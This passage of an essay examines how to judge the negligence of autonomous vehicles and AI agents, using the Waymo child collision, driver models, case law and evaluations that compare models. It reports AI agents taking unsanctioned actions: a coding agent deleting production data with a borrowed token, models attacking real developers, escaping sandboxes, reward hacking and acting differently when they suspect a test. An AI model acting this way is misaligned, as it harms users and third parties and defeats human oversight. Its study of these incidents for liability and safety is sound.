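The comparison can also vary the driver's approach speed instead of reflexes. If a human driving at 17 mph takes one second to respond, the car covers 7.60 metres, then brakes for another 1.16 metres before reaching the child, so she must have appeared 8.76 metres ahead. A driver with the same reflexes who had already slowed to 12 mph (5.36 m/s) would cover 5.36 metres before braking and 1.80 metres while braking. That car would stop after 7.16 metres, 1.6 metres short of her. The one-second assumption hardly matters, because the slower driver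 stops in time for any shared response time above about 0.3 seconds.

The same reasoning applies to the Waymo car with its own reaction time. At a constant braking rate, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, a difference of 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225, so driving 2 mph slower could have been enough to avoid the collision. This calculation ignores the time brakes take to reach full force and assumes that the child appears at the same distance in each case.

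The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary facts in March. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the 17 mph speed and places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. If the car came from the slower zone, as its route suggests, it left that zone about two seconds before the impact. Five cars facing the other way were queued at a stop sign. The child got out of the fifth, ran between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, and crossed into the Waymo car's path. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path.

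*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". Comparing the car with the NIEON model doesn't help answer that question, because the model is given the car's own speed and so can't be used to show that the speed was wrong.

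Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes this criticism in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that the right comparison is a careful and competent human who adjusts to visible risk, and that a child stepping out from between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He also told Axios for *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

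None of this proves that the car was careless. It was 8 mph under the limit, so it may already have been adjusting to its surroundings, and Koopman concedes that outsiders don't know. But a car under the limit can still be going too fast, because California also prohibits driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. In Hand's formula, the burden of slowing from 17 to 12 mph is about five and a half seconds for every 100 metres of street. To avoid hindsight bias, we have to count that delay on every school street at drop-off time, not only on the one where a child ran out, but the burden still looks small.

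*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes "careful," which can mean noticing risk in time, from "competent," which can mean handling the vehicle well once a situation is critical. The 14 mph figure is evidence that the Waymo car was competent. Kusano and colleagues defend NIEON as a model of reasonable driving, but they define "reasonable" as attentive and unimpaired, which leaves out caution.

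### Waymo's reply and the ReD model

Waymo has long described NIEON as one method among several. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano et al., 2023) mentions a wider safety case that includes "drivership", meaning whether the car behaves as a good citizen of the road. This is a fair defense of how Waymo decides to release its software, but a weaker one for Santa Monica, where Waymo published only the collision-speed comparison.

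Waymo developed a newer model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD represents a careful and competent driver and, unlike models of last-second reactions, can represent one who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

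Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. It holds that living things act to minimise surprise, which here means the gap between what they observe and what they expect and prefer to observe. A driver prefers to make progress, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and not hit anything. ReD gives each possible plan a score:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high when a plan will probably lead to what the driver prefers. Epistemic value is high when a plan will produce useful information, such as a better view round a parked van. The driver picks the plan with the lowest score, in a loop that repeats many times:

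1. The driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how big it looks and how fast its image grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines many paths the vehicle might take, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules until the vehicle breaks one.
3. If the current plan looks bad, surprise builds up. Below a threshold, the driver carries on as before.
4. Above the threshold, the driver considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best.
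5. The driver acts, losing 0.2 seconds if a foot has to move between pedals.

In one simulation, the modelled driver was following another car at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) when the car ahead braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot took 0.2 seconds, so the driver began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

The researchers compared ReD with human drivers in three situations:

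| Situation | Human data | What ReD got right | What it got wrong or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Pooled studies of braking times, and recordings from real roads in the US and Africa | It reacted more slowly when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was greater | It crashed at gaps of half a second, where there were no human data to check it against |
| An oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane | A simulator study in Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers for each of three angles | Which way people swerved, and at which angle most of them crashed | At the shallowest angle it steered at least half a second too late |
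| A car turns right at a red light without giving way | A simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with 26 drivers for each of two versions | Typical response times, mostly within 0.2 seconds | It crashed slightly less often than people and its response times varied less |

The last row is the most convincing because the researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit the other two situations and did not change it for this one.

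ReD imitates people who took part in simulator studies, and Waymo calls the result careful and competent. But a good imitation of people is not necessarily a good standard of care. When the oncoming car drifted over at the middle angle, most of the human drivers crashed, and ReD crashed in 82 percent of simulations. Schumann and colleagues count this as a success, and for a description of human behaviour it is. When they let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in only 52 percent. It isn't obvious which version is the competent driver. *Blyth v Birmingham* raises the same difficulty, because "reasonable" there could mean what people usually do or what they ought to do.

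The published tests also don't cover anything like the Santa Monica incident. All three involve only cars and start with another driver's mistake. The researchers leave two things to future work: the perception a driver needs to notice a pedestrian stepping into the road, and a fuller treatment of people hidden behind obstacles. An earlier version of the model did handle driving past obstructions, so Waymo's claim about anticipation is plausible. Someone would still have to check ReD against how careful people drive past a school at 8:30 in the morning. Waymo has released the research code, which helps, but only for non-commercial use, and it is unclear whether that covers a claimant's paid expert.

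### "Careful and competent" drivers in British and UN rules

Waymo and Koopman both use a phrase from traffic law. In Great Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The civil courts are equally strict. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of an experienced driver, because a victim suffers just as much from a beginner's mistake. A developer who argued in an English court that its agent was new could therefore expect little sympathy.

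The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average driver is sometimes tired or on the phone. The standard governs which vehicles may use the road. Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to prove that a human would have done better.

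UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, represents the competent human driver with two mathematical models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate crashes the automated system should prevent from those it could not be expected to prevent. One model uses fixed thresholds. It starts to react once a neighbouring car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat.

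Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the threshold model and the predictive model on 38 real near-crashes from American roads. In each, a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They replaced the human's braking in each recording with each model's. The threshold model typically braked half a second later than the human had, and it crashed three times. The predictive model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human and never crashed, but it sometimes reacted to small movements that a sensible driver would ignore.

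The human drivers in the study were probably not exceptional, since two-thirds of them were under 35. Yet they avoided three crashes that an official "competent and careful" driver model did not. A manufacturer judged by the threshold model could call a crash unpreventable when ordinary people would have prevented it, while the predictive model could expose a manufacturer to blame for a crash that no human would have avoided. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests in general focus on avoiding collisions and neglect other aspects of good driving.

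Experts disagree this much about braking behind a car that cuts in, even though cameras record people doing it every day. They will find it harder to model a competent database administrator, because there is no comparable archive of engineers nearly deleting data by mistake.

### The professional standard

For work that requires special training, courts compare the defendant with an ordinary member of the profession rather than an ordinary person. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when the hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.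 In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis.

American malpractice law varies by state. Courts traditionally asked what doctors in the same field customarily did, and relied on other doctors to tell them. Some have refused to let custom decide. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. The test was cheap and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a new statement of malpractice law that puts reasonable care ahead of custom.

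These rules suit an agent that does one recognisable professional job, such as reading X-rays, because a court can ask radiologists whether a responsible colleague would have missed the same tumour. The rules suit coding agents less well. English courts can apply *Bolam* to any skilled occupation, but American courts have mostly declined to recognise malpractice by programmers, so they would probably apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care. If engineers disagree about how much freedom to give an agent, *Bolam* favours the defendant, who only needs to find one respectable group of engineers that gives agents as much.

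*Bolam* also sets the standard of care by the skill a person professes to have. By analogy, a company that advertises its agent as a senior engineer should find it hard to argue after an incident that a court should compare the agent with a trainee.

### When the machine is better than the human

In November 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability and new technologies proposed that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as it would be for the helper. The technology's conduct should be judged mainly by what the law expects of human helpers. Once the technology outperforms people, it should instead be judged against comparable technology that the business could be expected to use. The proposal never became EU law.

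Once machines outperform people, it is reasonable to judge them against the best machines instead. Suppose a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as the best robots would, but still shorter than a surgeon's. A patient whom the hospital has told to expect robotic precision gets little comfort from the comparison with a surgeon. It is hard to decide when to switch benchmarks, because machines do not overtake people at every task at once. Waymo's cars seem to have overtaken human drivers at emergency braking. Koopman thinks the data suggest that they are perhaps ten times worse than people around stopped school buses, while Waymo says it is confident that they are better. It would make more sense to switch benchmarks task by task than all at once.

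### An engineer at PocketOS's keyboard

A competent engineer would fairly clearly have done better than the PocketOS agent. They might have corrected the mismatched credentials or asked a colleague, but they would not have taken a token from an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume without checking what was on it. People do destroy live data, as in January 2017, when an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, wiped the wrong database server during a late-night repair and customers lost about six hours of work. But that engineer had confused two servers, whereas the PocketOS agent never established what it was deleting. A person would also probably have used Railway's dashboard, which has a 48-hour delay, so the same bad decision might have done no lasting damage. An investigator should start the comparison before the agent took the token. Otherwise the test has the same limitation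 as NIEON and skips the question of whether the engineer would have taken it.

Other cases will be harder because agents differ from people in ways that affect the standard of care, such as speed. Courts make allowances for a person who has to act in an emergency. An agent is rarely in that position, since it can read a hosting company's documentation in seconds and check a volume's contents for a few cents. Under Hand's formula, an agent may therefore be required to take precautions that would be a nuisance for a person. Speed also removes the natural safeguard of slow work. Someone deleting 48,000 files by hand, or a colleague, would have noticed the mistake long before the end.

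Scale causes a different problem. An engineer who carries out ten risky operations every working day for 40 years performs about 100,000 in total. With an error rate of one disaster per million operations, the engineer has roughly a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in their career, which most employers would accept. If 100,000 copies of an agent have the same error rate and each carries out one risky operation a day, they will cause a disaster every ten days on average. The comparison with the engineer is still fair for a deployer running one copy, but it is too lenient on the developer, who can protect every customer by fixing the fault once.

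Some agents also have skills that no ordinary professional has. The American Law Institute's general summary of negligence law counts above-average skill among the circumstances for judging a person's conduct, so a person who has it must use it. On that principle, an agent that can find obscure security flaws in minutes should be expected to notice that a token has far too much power. But a human with such abilities would also have common sense. Mythos 5 could break into a company's database, but it explained away hours of evidence that the internet was real, something no human security tester would have doubted.

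Comparing an agent with a competent human is most misleading for errors like that. Judges and jurors may excuse a mistake they can imagine making, even if the agent could easily have avoided it, but they will almost automatically find a bizarre one careless, even if the agent makes far fewer mistakes overall. This is one reason some scholars would rather compare accident rates across humans and AI together. If courts punished only the strange failures, developers would do best by making agents that fail in the same ways as people, whether or not they failed less often.

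## Would other AI models have done better?

An accident rate counts every failure equally, however strange the failure looks to a juror. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes a legal test based on such rates. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of task. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with people would set the standard too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because there are too few similar systems.

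### An average of people and machines

Suppose that human drivers and two self-driving systems, A and B, cover 100 million miles a year between them in some city. All the figures are invented:

| Driver | Crashes per million miles | Miles in year 1 (millions) | Crashes in year 1 | Miles in year 5 (millions) | Crashes in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.0 | 90 | 360 | 40 | 160 |
| System A | 2.0 | 8 | 16 | 50 | 100 |
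| System B | 3.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 35 |
| Everyone | | 100 | 383 | 100 | 295 |

In year 1 the average is 3.83 crashes per million miles, so B passes with 3.5. By year 5 system A has taken over half the driving and the average has fallen to 2.95, so B fails even though its driving hasn't changed.

Diamantis considers this rising standard an advantage, and also argues that the test would lead companies to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. But whether an algorithm makes people safer depends on what it replaces. B had 35 crashes over its 10 million miles in year 5, while human drivers would have had 40 over the same distance and system A would have had 20. B therefore makes the city safer if its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, and more dangerous if they would otherwise have used A, but the test finds B negligent in both cases.

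The verdict is also uncertain because there were so few crashes. With only seven in year 1, the 95 percent interval for B's true rate runs from about 1.4 to 7.2 per million miles. Even with 35 crashes in year 5, the interval is 2.4 to 4.9, which includes the average that B supposedly exceeded. The test is easier to apply to driving than to deletions, because somebody records the miles. Nobody knows how many storage volumes engineers and coding agents delete each year, or how many of those deletions are mistakes, so nobody could apply the test to the PocketOS agent.

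Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, uses safety records differently. Abbott thought that American law probably made suppliers strictly liable for injuries caused by autonomous machines, while people who caused the same injuries were liable only if they had been careless. That would discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. Abbott therefore proposed that a supplier who could show its machine was safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. The court would examine what the machine did, not how its maker designed it, and the supplier would pay if the act was careless. (The starting assumption is shakier for software agents, since American courts have not settled whether they are products.)

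Abbott's second, more radical proposal is that courts should judge people by what a "reasonable computer" would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead. People could still drive, but they might be liable even if they did their best. Eventually courts would apply the same standard to computers, comparing them with other computers.

Abbott's first proposal separates the question of whether a machine is safe enough in general from the question of whether a particular act was careless. An accident rate is evidence only on the first question. Under Diamantis's test, all seven of B's victims in year 1 would lose, including anyone it hit while running a red light, and all 35 in year 5 would win, including any whose crash B could not have avoided. If B had matched the year 5 average, it would have had 29.5 crashes instead of 35. So only about 16 percent of its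 crashes are due to its being worse than average, and nobody can tell which ones. This matters a great deal to a judge or an adjuster deciding one claim, though it may not matter if the goal is to make developers pay for the risks they create, which is Diamantis's main aim.

Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract on LexBlog) that existing tort principles can resolve many AI liability problems with little or no change. One such principle is the ordinary test for defective design. Other models' behaviour could be evidence under that test, because it would help show whether a safer design was possible.

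### Putting other models in the same situation

An investigator can examine a single act by giving other models the same task. The UK AI Security Institute did this unintentionally in July 2026, when it ran seven models on the hacking challenge that led to the fake accounts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with one of 79 runs (about 1 percent) for the other six models combined. This comparison has an advantage over later ones because the models were on the real internet. But the runs were not fully independent, and the comparison would be unfair to Mythos 5 if it had received more than its share of the faulty prompts.

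The institute then built a larger, simulated comparison, in which Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 hacking challenges and eight models, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The five stages were researching an outside party, preparing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code. The first two affect nobody outside the exercise.

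Anthropic built its own version of the hacking exercise, which the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a compromised software package or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate set of ordinary coding scenarios, the model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

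| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave its sandbox during coding work (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
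| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | – |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst in both hacking tests. Together with the July runs, these results are good evidence that it was less careful than other models available at the time, and they would help anyone suing over a similar attack.

The rest of the ranking is much less reliable. Opus 5 attacked in 1 percent of the institute's runs but did severe harm in 31 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used an AI model to run the simulation and try to draw out bad behaviour. A claimant and a defendant could each cite a respectable test that supported their case. The newer models also aren't consistently safer. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's hacking exercise, but slightly worse than the older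 Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They improved on the older models more clearly in the coding scenarios.

Those coding scenarios are the closest to the PocketOS deletion, though the match is loose. They offered no permitted way to finish the task, whereas the PocketOS agent could have reported the mismatched credentials and waited. Opus 4.6, the model involved in the deletion, tried to get past the boundary in 56 percent of runs, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70 percent, so PocketOS would not obviously have been safer with Sonnet 4.6.

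A low attack rate doesn't always mean that a model was careful. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's scenarios, but its chain of thought mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5, by contrast, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, before reaching the limit on the number of turns. It had created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs, so its rate of 8 percent for the final stage might have been higher in longer tests. An investigator needs to record whether and why each peer model stopped.

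A high rate can be just as hard to interpret. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) examines the ten scenarios in which that model had misbehaved most in early testing. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether outsiders were in scope and often attacked them anyway, sometimes after classifying the attack as allowed. This looks like a serious failure of judgment, but the model also usually recognised that its surroundings were fake, so its 32 percent rate may be a poor guide to what it would do to a real maintainer.

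### Swapping in another model halfway

An investigator can load the log of the actual incident and let a different model take the next step. Anthropic did this with nine models on three incidents, loading each log up to just before the original model did something harmful.

No model did best in all three incidents. In replays from Mythos 5's log, Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 held back in only about 23 percent. In replays from the internal research model's log, Opus 5 almost never held back, although the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 was the most consistent, holding back in roughly 75 to 85 percent of replays of each incident. A defendant whose agent failed in one incident could therefore point out that the supposedly better model would have failed in another, but that would be a weak answer to a claim about the first incident.

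A more basic problem with the swap is that the new model takes over work it might never have started. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 frequently continued the attack when Järviniemi and colleagues loaded them with Mythos 5's history from July. In the institute's fresh scenarios, the same models had tried to deliver malicious code in 0 and 1 percent of runs. The measures differ, since preparing an attack also counted as continuing it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the inherited history mattered.

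A late swap mostly tests whether the peer model would abandon a bad plan, while a fresh start tests whether it would have made one. If the complaint is that a deployer chose the wrong model, the fresh start is the fairer test, because the deployer would have used the other model from the beginning. The late swap is more useful if the complaint is about supervision, for example that a second model should have reviewed the first one's work before it went out.

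### Why some newer models did better

One explanation is that developers have improved their training. Anthropic gave its models 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Opus 5 scored about 4.4 early in the trial-and-error stage of its training and improved as training went on. In a separate experiment, adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning.

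Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks taught some models to cheat. As evidence, it cites a version of Opus 4.8 that its researchers deliberately trained to exploit loopholes in how tasks were scored. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, this version attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked. However, Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so the training explanation is plausible but incomplete.

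The other explanation is that newer models are better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and that models that suspected a test generally didn't attack. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in their scenarios, but they think it may have behaved well in their replay of the July incident partly because it suspected a test.

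In Anthropic's results, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do harm once they had. This fits the training explanation fairly well, but it doesn't establish how either model would behave on the real internet, where Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion.

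When an investigator replays one model with and without an extra fact, the model's suspicion that it is being tested should affect both sets of replays to a similar degree. Suspicion affects the results unequally when the comparison is between a model that rarely suspects a test and one that often does. A claimant who wants to show that the developer could have built a more careful agent needs the improvement to come from training, not from the agent behaving well only when it suspects a test. This makes the July runs stronger evidence than their small number suggests, and it makes developers' records of how each model behaves in real use more useful too.

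### When every model makes the same mistake

If an investigator gives the PocketOS task to five peer models and all of them delete the volume, the defendant will say that no agent could have been expected to do better.

The strength of that argument depends on whether the models fail independently. Suppose each of the five models would spot the danger 80 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it only once in about 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), so five failures would be strong evidence that the danger was hard to see. If the models always failed together, all five would miss it one time in five, and the other four failures would add no evidence beyond the first.

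There are good reasons to expect different models to fail in the same situations. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reviews evidence that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of web pages, with similar architectures and methods, and the models learn to predict text in the same way.

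In the institute's study, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the software maintainer was real, and every model sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 such reasons. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 tended to favour the same ones, though Mythos 5 used them more often. Anthropic built all three, so an investigator who used only those three would be consulting closely related models.

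American law has dealt with a whole industry falling short before. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the negligence formula in the *Anna C* case, ruled in 1932 that the tugs were still at fault because suitable radios were available and cheap. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

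Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care in American courts but does not usually define it. Lawfare explains that reasonable care is the default standard and that customary care replaces it only in special circumstances. Five models that all delete the volume show at most what agents customarily do. They don't show that a confirmation step would have been too burdensome, as a defendant relying on Hand's reasoning would need to argue.

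Diamantis's test deals with shared faults better than a comparison between models does, because the average includes people. If all self-driving systems failed to recognise the same kind of obstacle, their crashes would still count against them as long as humans did most of the driving. This protection weakens as humans drive less, and in the invented city it is much weaker by year 5, when they drive only 40 percent of the miles.

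### Choosing the models and running the test

A peer model must have been available and able to do the task at the time. GPT-6 Astra is therefore not a peer for judging an attack in July if nobody could obtain it until later. A later model might still show that a more careful design was possible, though US federal courts restrict the use of later improvements to prove fault.

The right list of models to compare also depends on the defendant. A deployer could choose only among models it could obtain, and most businesses could not obtain Mythos 5 itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered it only by invitation, for defensive security work. A developer had more options, including any safer version it had finished but not released. Both lists should leave out models too weak for the task, since such a model might avoid deleting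 a production database only because it couldn't find it.

Even with a fair list, someone has to decide how much worse than its peers an agent must be. Using the best model as the standard would make every other developer negligent by definition, while using the typical model would lower the standard whenever the industry was careless. Hand's ruling suggests a middle way, because he didn't count how many tugs had radios before deciding. A single careful rival is useful evidence if it shows what precaution was available and how easy it was to adopt. When an agent does far worse than nearly all its peers, as Mythos 5 did, the gap needs an explanation even before anyone has identified the missing precaution.

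Customers buy a product, which can behave very differently from the bare model. Both the institute and Anthropic ran their tests without the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic later found that the opening instructions in its own three main incidents would have triggered the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model. Testing without filters is appropriate for a complaint about how the developer trained the model, but if the complaint is about what a customer bought, the investigator should test the products as sold. In the PocketOS case, that means also running Opus 4.6 inside a different coding tool. If that tool asked for approval before deleting anything, the comparison would suggest that Cursor was at fault rather than Anthropic.

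The people who run these comparisons often have an interest in the result. Anthropic tested its own models. In the institute's study, Opus 5 graded OpenAI's models and itself. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5 were unfavorable. But a rival developer asked to supply a peer model for a lawsuit would know that a good result could win it customers, and might supply the model with its most cautious settings.

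Developers can also prepare for a known test. Anthropic has made its three groups of scenarios a standard part of testing before release and has published the transcript of Mythos 5's incident, which future models may read in training. Both steps are sensible for safety, but they make the same scenarios less useful for comparing later models. An investigator could reduce these problems by fixing the list of models and settings before the first run, writing new scenarios, and hiding the models' names from whoever grades the results. Having an outsider do the work would also help. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents independently, and the UK institute is sharing its own transcripts with METR.

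### Asking a model what is reasonable

Describing the incident to several models and asking what a reasonable agent would have done would take far fewer resources. Patel and colleagues tested something close to this. They put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount of something, and the other half estimated the ideal amount. The questions included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how long police should hold a driver at a traffic stop. Each model answered each question 20 times.

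The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied much less. For example, nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, while people disagreed with one another. Jurors are supposed to bring different experiences to such a question, but a panel of chatbots would mostly repeat one view.

Some answers also leaned towards governments and companies. The median person thought a car manufacturer should spend 15 percent of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5 percent. For the detention of an immigrant before removal, the median answers were 10 days from people and 90 days from models. Across all the questions, the models agreed slightly more with respondents who were older, white, male or more educated. The questions were short and asked only for a number, so models might do better with a full account of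 an incident. But the answer on safety spending is a bad sign for using a chatbot to judge whether a company took enough care.

A model's opinion is also poor evidence of its own behaviour. In the institute's replay of the July incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight or absent for the others.

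When Anthropic questioned Opus 5 about the internal research model's incident, it nearly always acknowledged that the reasoning in the log was biased. But when Anthropic replayed the same log and let Opus 5 act, it nearly always took the next step in the attack. If a defendant reports that five chatbots all said they would not have deleted PocketOS's volume, this shows only that the chatbots can recognise a mistake when somebody points it out.

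That ability could still help a claimant. If a model can usually recognize, when asked, that an action would harm someone, the developer could have the software query it before each irreversible step and stop the agent if the answer is yes. A separate copy of the model should answer, because the working agent's earlier reasoning may bias it toward the plan. The check would probably cost a few cents, so a developer that left it out would have trouble arguing that the precaution was too burdensome.

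## Did the agent break its developer's own rules?

A model asked whether its next action is acceptable needs a standard to judge it by, and the largest developers have each written one. A developer will find it hard to call this standard unfair, because it wrote the specification itself before the incident. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026.

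### What the two documents require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition on 29 October 2026. It organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Underneath is a ranking of instructions that OpenAI calls the chain of command. Nobody can override the "root" rules. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers". A company like Cursor would be one.)

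The edition OpenAI (2025) published the previous October sets out the rules for agents in detail. An agent may act alone only within "a clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". If it can't finish the task within that scope, it should "notify the user and seek approval". Even within it, the agent should avoid side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and consider making a backup or a trial run first. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the approved response is to offer to archive them instead.

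Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The relevant difference is that the rule on side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

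OpenAI has kept a root-level rule that models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even in an apparent simulation. Comparing models could not settle whether GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the UK institute's simulated tasks show what it would do in the real world. But the attacks still broke OpenAI's rule unless the model's instructions said the consequences were unreal.

Anthropic's constitution contains fewer rules and more explanation. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. When Claude works autonomously, Anthropic asks it to use "special caution about potentially destructive actions", and adds that waiting for a person is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Claude should also stay within what people have asked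 and authorised it to do. When it meets an obstacle, it should be wary of reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, and slow to decide that a situation isn't real.

Mythos 5 did almost exactly that when it explained away hours of evidence that the internet was real. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-purpose models, and could argue that a model it offers only by invitation isn't one of them. An investigator should first check whether the constitution covers the model in question.

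### The human professional comes back in

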